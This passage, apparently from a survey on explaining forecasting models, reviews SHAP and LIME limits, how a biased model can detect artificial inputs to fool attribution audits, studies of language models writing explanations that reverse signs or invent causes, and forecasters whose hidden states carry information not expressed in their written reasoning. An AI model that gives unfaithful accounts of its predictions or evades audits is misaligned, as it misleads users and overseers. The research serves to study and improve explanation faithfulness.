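A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a biased model can be made to look harmless. A lender's model could, for instance, use nationality to score real applicants but switch to income whenever an input looks artificial. The attribution method would then point to income, because most of the inputs it tries would be scored that way, and an explainer who honestly reported the result would give a false account. *SHLIME* (2025)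 proposes a defense. An auditor could also compare real applicants who differ in little besides nationality, because real inputs should not trigger the switch.

The substitution can also be deliberate. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) explains a complicated combination of forecasters by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The resulting attributions describe the surrogate rather than the original ensemble. If a surrogate used the bank-closure flag to imitate the toy forecaster, it would match all the forecaster's past forecasts, but its attributions would identify the wrong input.

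Some attribution methods may hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a simple check, which is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and see whether the attributions change. They should, because the weights hold everything the model has learned. If the toy forecaster's 10 became −3, any useful attribution for the holiday would change too.

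*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which highlight parts of images, among the methods that failed. A similar method could highlight every sharp peak in a demand series regardless of which forecaster it was supposed to explain, and the result would look sensible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the sanity check depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. A failure may therefore reflect the chosen task as well as the method. The original failures also involved particular image methods, so they aren't evidence against SHAP or LIME.

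### What a credit can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive credit is not, in general, a reliable sign that increasing the input would raise the forecast further, though people often read it that way.

Imagine two forecasters that predict demand from temperature alone:

| Forecaster | At 10 °C (baseline) | At 20 °C (today) | At 21 °C |
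|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 100 | 100.5 |
| B | 95 | 100 | 99 |

SHAP attributions must sum to the difference between today's forecast and the baseline forecast, so temperature gets +5 in both cases. That number alone doesn't show whether one more degree would raise the forecast, as in A, or lower it, as in B.

The theorem generalizes this example under four conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete, so its credits add up to the difference between the forecast and the average baseline forecast. It is also linear, so if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both requirements, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input.
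2. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
3. The possible models are varied enough to combine any behavior of interest within that range with a simple bent line outside it. Moderately large neural networks are.
4. The user sees only the attributions.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a forecast rises or falls with temperature. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict on a rising model and sensitivity the chance on a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

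specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than chance. The same is true when the user tries to find out whether the forecast responds to small changes in temperature at all.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, simpler methods such as LIME and the gradient (the model's sensitivity to a tiny change) sometimes did much better. None of the datasets was a time series, so the experiments don't show how often the problem affects forecasting models.

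### A validation study for numerical predictions

Haag and colleagues designed a procedure for choosing an attribution method for numerical forecasts. They tested it by predicting the yearly electricity use per square meter of 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and the number of residents. They compared SHAP and LIME, both applied to an XGBoost model, with two readable models, linear regression and an explainable boosting machine. The latter adds up a separate curve for each input, much like Caruana's pneumonia model.

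Faithfulness was measured by how far the prediction moved when the input with the highest attribution was set to its average value. The test was repeated for the input with the most negative attribution.

| Method | Change after replacing the most positive input | Change after replacing the most negative input |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on XGBoost | −7.3 | +6.4 |
| LIME on XGBoost | −6.9 | +5.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | −7.9 | +5.1 |
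| Linear regression | −5.3 | +6.2 |

The predictions moved in the expected direction for all four, so the researchers concluded that they were all faithful. SHAP did somewhat better than LIME on the same model, which is the fairest comparison in the table. But even this comparison is slightly biased toward SHAP, because SHAP measures departures from an average and the test replaces inputs with their averages.

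Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Linear regression's attributions describe its calculation exactly because they come straight from its coefficients. So the model's smaller change for positive inputs shows only that those inputs had smaller effects in that model.

A more serious problem is that the overall score combines faithfulness with two measures of how steady the attributions are and with the accuracy of the model's predictions. Haag and colleagues include accuracy because explanations of a badly fitting model can lead to false conclusions about the world. That is a reasonable concern for someone choosing a whole forecasting system, but it makes a score for explanations depend partly on forecast accuracy. Linear regression came last overall, even though its coefficients show exactly how it reaches its predictions.

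The households' characteristics also weren't successive values of a series, so the study didn't test the problems with lags. Because it replaced only the inputs with the largest credits, it provides little evidence about the rest of the ranking.

### Which failures are avoidable

Defenders of attributions can fairly reply that many of these errors come from careless use. A developer can choose the interventional version, state the baseline, use a model that accepts missing inputs, and run LIME often enough to see how much its results vary.

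Grouping inputs helps with interactions and correlated lags. If the holiday and the weekday form one group, the group gets the full 10, and the credit doesn't have to be divided between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credits for groups can represent some simple functions that credits for single inputs can't. Grouping loses detail, though, since a credit for "the past week" doesn't show which day mattered.

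Some uses of feature attributions remain reliable despite the impossibility theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the common methods correctly recover a linear model's behavior, and that the gradient is reliable for tiny changes to an input. Their proof doesn't cover an on-off input like the holiday flag. In the toy forecaster, the holiday's credit of 10 against an ordinary week is exactly how much the forecast would fall without the holiday.

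For other questions, they recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In one of their examples, checking ten inputs for small effects with a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. But most written explanations make only a few claims, and attributions can help decide which to check. For the claim that warmer weather would raise tomorrow's forecast, a credit of +5 for temperature isn't enough support, but running the forecaster again at 21 °C would show whether the claim holds for that one-degree increase.

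## Errors introduced when a language model writes the explanation

A language model that turns correct attributions into sentences may still misread the numbers, leave some out or add reasons the attributions don't support. Some explainers receive no attributions and have to guess what drove the forecast.

### Explainers that have to guess

A language model given only a series' past values and the forecast can describe the forecast's shape, as in "demand will rise from 100 to 110," but any cause it gives is a guess.

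Readers may not notice when a language model is guessing why a prediction was made. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used pictures that an image classifier had mislabeled. In one, the classifier labeled a lighthouse a missile, but the label changed when software blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote one explanation with the information about the cloud and one without it. The informed explanation compared the cloud to a missile's trail, while the uninformed one attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape. The researchers also asked 82 people to explain such mistakes themselves and then read GPT-4's version. Participants found GPT-4's explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when they were informed and 66.8% of the time when they were not.

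Even the informed explanation was partly a guess, because the blurring showed that the cloud affected the classifier's answer but not that the classifier had mistaken the cloud for a trail.

Giving the explainer more information about the world doesn't solve this problem. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, the explainer received past and predicted values of the NASDAQ-100 stock index, economic statistics and news summaries. The researchers chose this material by extracting the factors that analysts had mentioned in earlier market reports. They didn't study how the forecasts were made, so the explainer had no information about that process. Its reports cover what analysts usually discuss, which may have little to do with what influenced the forecast.

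One sample report, dated November 29, 2024, also presents a forecast as fact. The prompt included predicted prices for individual stocks, and the report cites a rise in Qualcomm's share price "to USD 242.46 on 5 Dec", then six days away, as evidence of demand for semiconductor stocks. The report also gives a year-end target for the index, although the forecast it was meant to explain covered only one week. A reader with the explainer's inputs could catch both errors by comparing dates.

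### Turning attributions into sentences

Suppose an explainer receives correct attributions for the toy forecaster's 110. Compared with an ordinary week that starts from a demand of 95, last week's demand added 5 and the holiday added 10. The explainer writes:

"The forecast is 110. Last week's strong demand was the main reason, adding about 10. The holiday lowered the forecast slightly because offices will close. Cold weather raised it through extra heating."

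| Claim | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is 110 | The forecast | Correct |
| Last week's demand was the main reason | The attributions | Wrong, since the holiday added more |
| Last week's demand added about 10 | The attributions | Wrong, since it added 5 |
| The holiday lowered the forecast | The attributions | Wrong, since it added 10 |
| Offices will close | The offices' opening hours | True, but the forecaster has no data on offices |
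| Cold weather raised the forecast | The list of inputs | Wrong, since the forecaster has no weather input |

If an editor deleted the sentence about the holiday, the text would contain one fewer false claim but would leave out the largest contribution. Checking the remaining sentences wouldn't reveal the omission, so the evaluator also has to check that each large attribution appears in the text.

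In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often language models make errors like these. They trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower was a bad risk or a student would fail, and selected 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four datasets. Language models then wrote explanations of these decisions using each person's details and the three largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from every explanation so the researchers could compare them with the inputs. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

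| Explainer | Correct input values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five explainers mentioned at least 94% of the features they were given. However, they received SHAP values for only the three largest contributions, so their explanations were likely to omit any important factor ranked lower.

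The weaker models copied input values fairly well but often reversed the direction of an input's influence. In 86% of reversals, the explainer presented something that had counted in a person's favor as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience was always favorable, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Its stated reason was that people with more experience are more stable and committed.

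Sometimes the attributions contained no obvious reason for the decision. The researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at only a 10% predicted risk of failing, and in a third of the student cases the three largest attributions all pointed toward passing. A faithful explanation would have included both facts. Instead, the two Mistral models described strengths as weaknesses, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past."

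Explainers also named causes that the forecaster hadn't used. GPT-4o mini was told in its prompt that the model predicting student failure hadn't used students' health. It still mentioned health for 27.9% of the students with poorer health, compared with 1.8% of the others, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome.

The error rates come from credit, education and employment, so they may differ for time series. They also vary too much between explainers for any single rate to be a useful guide.

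### When the forecaster's rule sounds wrong

Language models seem most likely to misstate the direction of a feature's effect when that direction is surprising. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, reversed the order of importance and the signs in tables of SHAP values, so that scoring goals, for instance, appeared to reduce a football team's chance of winning an award. When four language models wrote explanations from the altered tables, they gave the original direction instead of the reversed one for 15% to 31% of the features, depending on the model and the run. With unaltered tables, they got at most about 4% of directions wrong.

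The models made these corrections most often for students' past class failures, whose reversed effect would have been especially hard to justify. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the models relied on their general knowledge rather than the table.

An explainer with this tendency might write that the holiday lowered the toy forecaster's output. Given the pneumonia model, it might write that asthma raised a patient's risk. Both statements would sound more sensible than the truth, but they would hide the rules that a grid operator or a doctor most needs to know.

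An explainer can also report every attribution correctly and then add an unsupported reason, as in "the holiday added 10 because visitors use more electricity." Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions. They prompted the model to include assumptions because these make the text easier to follow, but SHAP values can't confirm or refute them.

The researchers tried to detect bad assumptions with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to sound unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. It didn't rise consistently for explanations based on the reversed tables, probably because the language models had produced plausible-sounding reasons. Perplexity at best measures plausibility, so it wouldn't flag the claim about visitors.

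### Agreement with the data

A language model might at least detect false statements about the series itself. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 artificial series, each with a question, such as whether it contains a sudden jump, and three explanations. The correct explanation might report a jump of 451.51%. The partly correct one changed the numbers by up to 15%, for example to 470.4%. The incorrect one might state that there was no jump or put it in the wrong place.

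Six language models wrote explanations of their own, chose the best of the three, and labeled single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a correct explanation | 13% | 38% | Close to 0% |
| Choose the best of three | 41% | 84% | 33% |
| Label a single explanation | 29% | 72% | 33% |

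Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models are more reliable as judges than as writers. Every model scored higher as a judge, but guessing alone accounts for much of the difference. Two of the six models were near chance at labeling single explanations, which is the task a user with one explanation would need. The incorrect explanations were also deliberately wordy and hedged, so a judge could have spotted some by their style. Most of the models were small or old, and stronger ones may do much better.

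Even a perfect score on TSQueryBench wouldn't establish faithfulness, because the benchmark measures agreement with the data and includes no forecaster. For example, "Demand has risen in every cold week" might be true of all the town's records, but it wouldn't faithfully explain the toy forecaster's predictions, because that forecaster has no weather input.

Some checks could make an explanation less faithful. The NASDAQ study checks claims against rules of economics, such as the rule that a sustained rise in interest rates can't cause the index to rise, and the explainer has to rewrite any claim that breaks a rule. If a forecaster had learned to raise its forecast when interest rates rose, the check could remove that relationship from a faithful explanation. Similarly, a rule that holidays reduce demand could lead to a rewrite of the correct explanation for the toy forecaster's forecast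 of 110.

The study's other measures were readability and persuasiveness. A language model compared the generated reports with ones written by analysts and was instructed to choose which better explained "the observed market price changes." It preferred the analysts' reports in 70% of comparisons with those by GPT-4o mini. It never preferred them to reports by o3, a stronger model, although o3 wrote only five. Neither result shows whether the reports accurately describe the forecaster.

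### Why fluent explanations mislead

Readers usually have no way to tell whether a fluent explanation is faithful. In a second survey, Martens and colleagues showed 66 people without data-science training explanations that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values. These readers, who had not seen the SHAP values, found the explanations convincing in 93.2% of cases. A group of 36 data scientists, who had seen the values, found the explanations convincing in 77.8% of cases. The data scientists' expertise may account for some of the difference, but so may the chance to compare the text with the numbers. Five of the data scientists objected that the explanations contained assumptions that went beyond the data.

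The prompt contained a request for a plausible, fluent story and stated whether the model's prediction was correct, so information about accuracy could have shaped GPT-4's text. One of the study's published examples describes a loan applicant who lives in "their own house," although the accompanying table lists the housing as rented.

Explanations can also improve people's understanding. In another of the surveys, 68 people acted as bank employees and answered questions about a credit model, using a written explanation for some questions and a SHAP chart for others.

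| Task | With written explanation | With SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same lending decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The question about changing inputs is the most relevant because it tests whether people can predict the model's behavior. The large gain in choosing a summary may be partly due to matching words, since the prompt told GPT-4 to end each explanation with a summary. The survey had no condition without an explanation, so it shows that text can be better than a chart but not how much either one helps.

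Someone who understands an explanation may still trust the forecast too much. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues studied this with forecasts of household electricity use, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. In one task, the simulated readers estimated how far off a forecast would be. All of them had the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecaster's error figures.

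| Text supplied | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would produce. The right explanation clearly raised confidence. The wrong one had a borderline effect, which was not significantly different from the effect of the right one. The effects were small, but they suggest that reading a text can make people more confident regardless of its content.

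In a further experiment, explanations mainly made language models more likely to accept a forecast, even an unreliable one. The researchers corrupted the consumption figures so that they were too low for winter or too high for summer, then asked the language models whether the resulting forecasts were reliable. The models recognized 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. On normal weeks, explanations raised the share of forecasts correctly accepted as reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%, though this difference could be due to chance.

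Lukassen and colleagues describe the explanations in this experiment as faithful to the attributions for the corrupted inputs. But the explainers presented consumption as normal when they could have pointed out that it was strange for the season. A correct account of how a forecaster used bad data can therefore reassure a reader who should question the data.

Studies of people have found similar effects, mostly with charts and other visual explanations. Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the combined performance of person and system. In another, by Jesus and colleagues (2021), people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. An explanation can improve comprehension and still lead people to misplace their trust, so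 an evaluation of explanations should measure both.

### How people explain their own choices

People also give convincing but mistaken explanations of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

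Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about what would be a good reason for such a choice. In several experiments, observers given only a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

A separate explainer is like one of these observers because it explains a forecast it didn't make. General knowledge will often lead it to the right cause if the forecaster relies on factors people would expect, but it will probably be wrong if the real influence is as odd as the position of a pair of stockings. The explanations that undid the reversed SHAP values fit this pattern.

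The comparison with the shoppers is closer when a language model explains its own forecast, although self-explanations have a small advantage over outside ones. It is weaker in that the shoppers had no record of what had influenced them, whereas an explainer may have correct attributions in its prompt and still produce an explanation that contradicts them. The shoppers also presumably believed their explanations, and it isn't clear that a language model believes anything, but this doesn't affect faithfulness because a sincere explanation can still be wrong. A forecaster is also much easier to test than a shopper, since an evaluator can rerun it with one input changed and the first run won't affect the second.

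### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to prevent narration errors is to use a template, such as "[Input] raised the forecast by [amount] compared with [baseline]." Software fills in the blanks from the attributions, so unless it has a bug, it can't reverse a sign or invent a cause such as a cold spell. But it will repeat any error in the attributions, and the result may be dull to read. Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, compared templates with text from language models and found that users consistently preferred the language models' text. However, the language models also made unsupported claims based on general knowledge about sensors, and the prompts needed additional rules to address this.

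Better prompts can prevent many errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that told the language model to pay attention to the order and direction of the attributions. Depending on the model, the share of correct directions was between 77% and 92% with the short prompt and between 96% and 99% with the long one. Pourghasem found that supplying only the most important attributions also made explanations more faithful and complete.

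A developer can also check the text before anyone reads it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each input's value, direction and rank from the text. The system compares these with the SHAP table, and another language model writes corrections for the model that wrote the explanation. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested a similar extraction method, which flagged all 60 explanations written from scrambled tables and 1 of 53 correct ones.

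In the toy explanation, this check would catch both the claim that last week's demand was the main reason and the wrong direction given for the holiday's effect. It would miss the false "adding about 10" because it compares the value of each input, not the size of its contribution. It would need the full list of inputs to catch the error about cold weather. It couldn't test "because offices will close," since the table contains no reasons. The safest course is to delete such reasons or label them as background about the town.

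Extracting claims and comparing them with a table is safer than asking a language model for an overall verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare summaries while changing only the labels naming the kind of system behind each one. The models' verdicts and stated reasons shifted with the labels. Making the models record their evidence before they chose a winner reduced the problem.

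The explanation should state what the explainer couldn't see. If the explainer has attributions, the toy explanation could read, "Compared with a baseline of 95 for an ordinary week, last week's demand added 5 and the holiday added 10. The forecaster has no weather data." If it has only the history and the forecast, the explanation could read, "The forecast is 10 higher than last week's demand. The available information doesn't show why."

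Software should add these statements automatically, because an explainer may ignore the limits it has been given, as GPT-4o mini did with students' health. Readers may ignore the limits too. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, so that fluent prose can't obscure it. They haven't tested whether this makes readers more careful.

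## Forecasters built to follow their stated reasoning

Instead of a black box, a developer who wants trustworthy explanations can build a forecaster simple enough for people to read, or one that takes written reasoning as an input, so that the text helps produce the forecast.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The best-known case against explaining black boxes comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The argument of Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, runs roughly as follows:

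1. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. Users can't tell which inputs those are, so they can't fully trust any of the explanations.
4. High-stakes decisions require explanations that people can trust.
5. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to its calculation, and it is often about as accurate as a black box.
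6. People should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

An explanation that nearly always matches the black box's output can still name the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS scores. Race mattered in that model, and ProPublica concluded that it mattered in COMPAS too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, ProPublica's model would have named an input that COMPAS doesn't use. According to Rudin, a readable model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

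The fourth premise depends on the cost of a mistake. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts low-stakes uses such as online advertising with decisions in which a single false alarm could be one too many. Rudin adds that hidden calculations make ordinary slips harder to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a given case is

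1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

### True statements about part of a model

Rudin's second premise applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. "It added 10 for the holiday this week" makes only one claim about one forecast, and that claim is true of the toy forecaster. In line with this, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) allows that both readable models and separately explained ones can have faithful explanations, although separate explainers are more likely to produce plausible rationalizations.

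The third premise is harder to answer. Without access to the forecaster, a user can't tell a true partial description from a false one.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an approximate explanation can still be useful. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, by Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system they worked with highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgments.

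The first experiment is relevant to faithfulness, at least by the behavioral standard. The second shows only that highlights can improve decisions, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made decisions worse in other studies. Their comparison with human experts is a reason to accept imperfect explanations in practice, but not to think they are correct.

### A price forecaster with visible coefficients

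Rudin's fifth premise is partly a testable claim about accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful, well-organized inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpreting the results helped the team fix problems in the data and make larger gains. The pneumonia and household electricity models described earlier also fit this claim.

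Electricity prices are a harder case. LEAR, a standard statistical forecaster for them, predicts each hour of the next day with linear regressions. Its inputs include recent prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar power, and the day of the week. The fitting method, called the Lasso, pushes the coefficients of less useful inputs toward zero. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared LEAR with several black boxes on prices from 2021 to 2025. These are the mean absolute errors in euros per megawatt-hour:

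| Forecaster | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 15.93 | 14.86 |
| Neural network designed for electricity prices | 14.58 | 14.97 |
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 18.79 | 16.82 |

The best black box, TabPFN-3, had an error 21% lower than LEAR's in Germany and 11% lower in Poland, so choosing LEAR for its readability meant giving up accuracy. But TimesFM 2.5, also a black box, did worse than LEAR in both countries. How much the lost accuracy matters also depends on what the forecasts are for. Lipiecki and Weron simulated a battery owner who buys power when the forecast price is low and sells when it is high. With no limits on the bid prices, the owner earned only 2.4% more using TabPFN-3's forecasts than using LEAR's in Germany, and 3.6% more in Poland.

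Broader comparisons give mixed results. On the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* (2025), Chronos-2 reduced the error of a seasonal baseline by 35.5%, while AutoARIMA, which automatically chooses and fits a classical statistical model, reduced it by 11.6%. The test was somewhat unfavorable to AutoARIMA, which could use at most the last 1,000 values of each series and received the baseline's score on four tasks it didn't finish in time.

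In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 artificial series so that no model could have seen them in training. On one type of seasonal series, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM 3.0's when the history covered at least four seasonal cycles. With only two cycles, TimesFM 3.0's error was 42% lower than AutoARIMA's. On 101 real economic series from after TimesFM 3.0's documented training data, AutoARIMA had a slightly lower average error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A developer therefore has to measure how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses on their own data.

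The same study illustrates a drawback of black-box models. Some of the artificial series had leveled off near 200, but TimesFM 3.0 predicted on average that they would fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish what in the model caused this prediction. With a linear model, they could have traced the predicted fall to particular coefficients.

### Is a visible model a readable one?

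Developers can be wrong about which models are readable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention, the weights some networks assign to different parts of their input. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

LEAR computes its forecasts directly from its coefficients, but it has many of them. *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (2025) specifies a version with 247 coefficients for each hour of the day. Lipiecki and Weron average four regressions of similar size, fitted to periods from eight weeks to three years long, so about 1,000 coefficients can contribute to the forecast for a single hour. They also transform prices to reduce the influence of extreme values, so a coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed number of euros.

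A computer can trace any LEAR forecast exactly, but a person will still want a sentence that summarizes its hundreds of terms, such as "the price is high because little wind is expected." A readable forecaster shows how the calculation works, but somebody still has to check the summary against it.

### How TimeOmni-o1 uses its reasoning

TimeOmni-o1, the system by Zhang and colleagues that takes written reasoning as an input, combines two black boxes, Chronos-2 and the language model Qwen3.5-9B. It works in five steps:

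1. Chronos-2 converts the history of the series into an internal representation.
2. Another component compresses this representation and passes it to the language model, along with a description of an upcoming event.
3. The language model writes its reasoning and then an instruction. The instruction gives the period the event will affect and the direction, shape and relative size of the effect.
4. A further component compresses the language model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes the series, the event description and its own text.
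5. Chronos-2 combines the compressed states with its representation of the history and produces the forecast.

The fifth step repeats in each layer of Chronos-2 that receives the states. If h is the layer's representation of the series and Z is the compressed hidden states, the update is

h ← h + tanh(g) × CrossAttention(h, Z)

Cross-attention selects the information in Z that is relevant to h, and g, a number learned in training, controls how much weight that information gets.

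One published example is a forecast of solar power in a German grid zone. On the previous three days, output had peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts. The weather report included a mix of sun and clouds, with light rain in the late afternoon. The language model's instruction was to forecast a peak well below the usual level, and TimeOmni-o1 forecast 1,144 megawatts. The actual peak was 1,090. When the researchers replaced the weather report with uninformative text, the forecast peak rose to 2,414.

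### The editing test

To test whether the forecast depends on the instruction, Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentence about the size of the effect with each of five alternatives, left the rest of the text unchanged, and recorded the highest point of each forecast during the affected period. The alternatives ranged from a peak at only a small fraction of the usual high level to one well above the usual highs.

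A rank correlation measures how well the order of the five peaks matches the order of the five statements. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

where d is the difference between a statement's rank and the rank of its peak. A perfect match gives 1, and swapping two neighboring peaks gives 0.9. The average was 0.74, compared with zero for chance. In 97.0% of cases, the highest statement gave a higher peak than the lowest, compared with 50% for chance.

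This is good evidence that the stated size affects the forecast, which a post-hoc explanation cannot do. But the test checks only the order of the peaks, not their sizes. Peaks of 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 would score a perfect 1, even though the lowest statement specifies a tiny fraction of the usual level. The 97.0% figure also excludes the three middle statements.

The researchers edited reference texts from their dataset, not TimeOmni-o1's own reasoning. They tested its own reasoning only by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the text matched the forecast. The average was 3.26, compared with 2.53 when they paired forecasts with text from other samples. A 3 means that the broad direction is right but some detail is clearly wrong. So the instruction influences the forecast but often doesn't describe it accurately.

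The test also did not check the stated reasons. It could show that "well below the usual highs" lowers a solar forecast, but not that the language model produced those words because of the rain. Removing the rain from the weather report would test that claim.

### Information that bypasses the text

An explanation can pass the editing test perfectly and still be unfaithful. Suppose a new forecaster for the town starts from 100, adds whatever change the written instruction states, and adds another 10 whenever the event description mentions a holiday. If the text reads, "Offices will close for the holiday, so demand should fall by 12," the forecast is 100 − 12 + 10 = 98.

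| Change stated in the instruction | Forecast |
|---|---|
| −20 | 90 |
| −16 | 94 |
| −12 | 98 |
| −8 | 102 |
| −4 | 106 |

The forecasts follow the instruction exactly, so the rank correlation is 1. But the text leaves out the 10 that the holiday adds to the forecast by another route. An evaluator could find this effect by keeping the text fixed and deleting the holiday from the event description, which would lower the forecast from 98 to 88.

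TimeOmni-o1's forecasts can draw on information outside the stated reasoning, because the hidden states that reach Chronos-2 also cover the series and the event description. Even the states at the positions of the written words can hold information that the words don't express. Training may encourage this. Zhang and colleagues use the forecast's error to adjust the language model through its hidden states, which rewards any useful information there, even if it doesn't appear in the text.

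Their results suggest that the route can have a large influence on the forecast. They scored forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole range of predicted values with the outcome (lower is better). Chronos-2 scored 0.129 after training on the same series without any text, and the full TimeOmni-o1 scored 0.116. A version trained without reasoning traces did about 6% worse than the full system, or roughly 0.123, so close to half of the improvement over Chronos-2 was possible without the written reasoning. In the solar example, the version trained without traces also responded to the weather report, lowering the peak to 820 megawatts. The full system may rely less on this route, but nobody has measured how much.

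When the researchers swapped in event descriptions from other samples, the forecasts got worse. The swap affects both the reasoning and the hidden states for the event, so it can't separate their effects on the forecast. Changing the event while keeping the reasoning fixed would do that.

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. They first estimate concepts that people can name, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then predict the outcome from those estimates. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a component trained to predict a concept can also carry other information, and in the worst case could encode the whole input. Editing the component may then change more than the named concept, which makes the result hard to interpret.

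*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. A model that uses only the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, so higher accuracy shows that it also uses other information. A similar test for TimeOmni-o1 would replace its reasoning with that from another sample and check whether the forecast still responds to the original event.

### Narrower channels

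Developers can also limit what reaches the forecaster. Almudévar and colleagues describe concept models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparable forecasting system, ChronoSteer, which converts a language model's instruction into one of nine fixed instructions. A user could see which instruction the forecaster received, but some detail is lost because nine instructions can't express every event.

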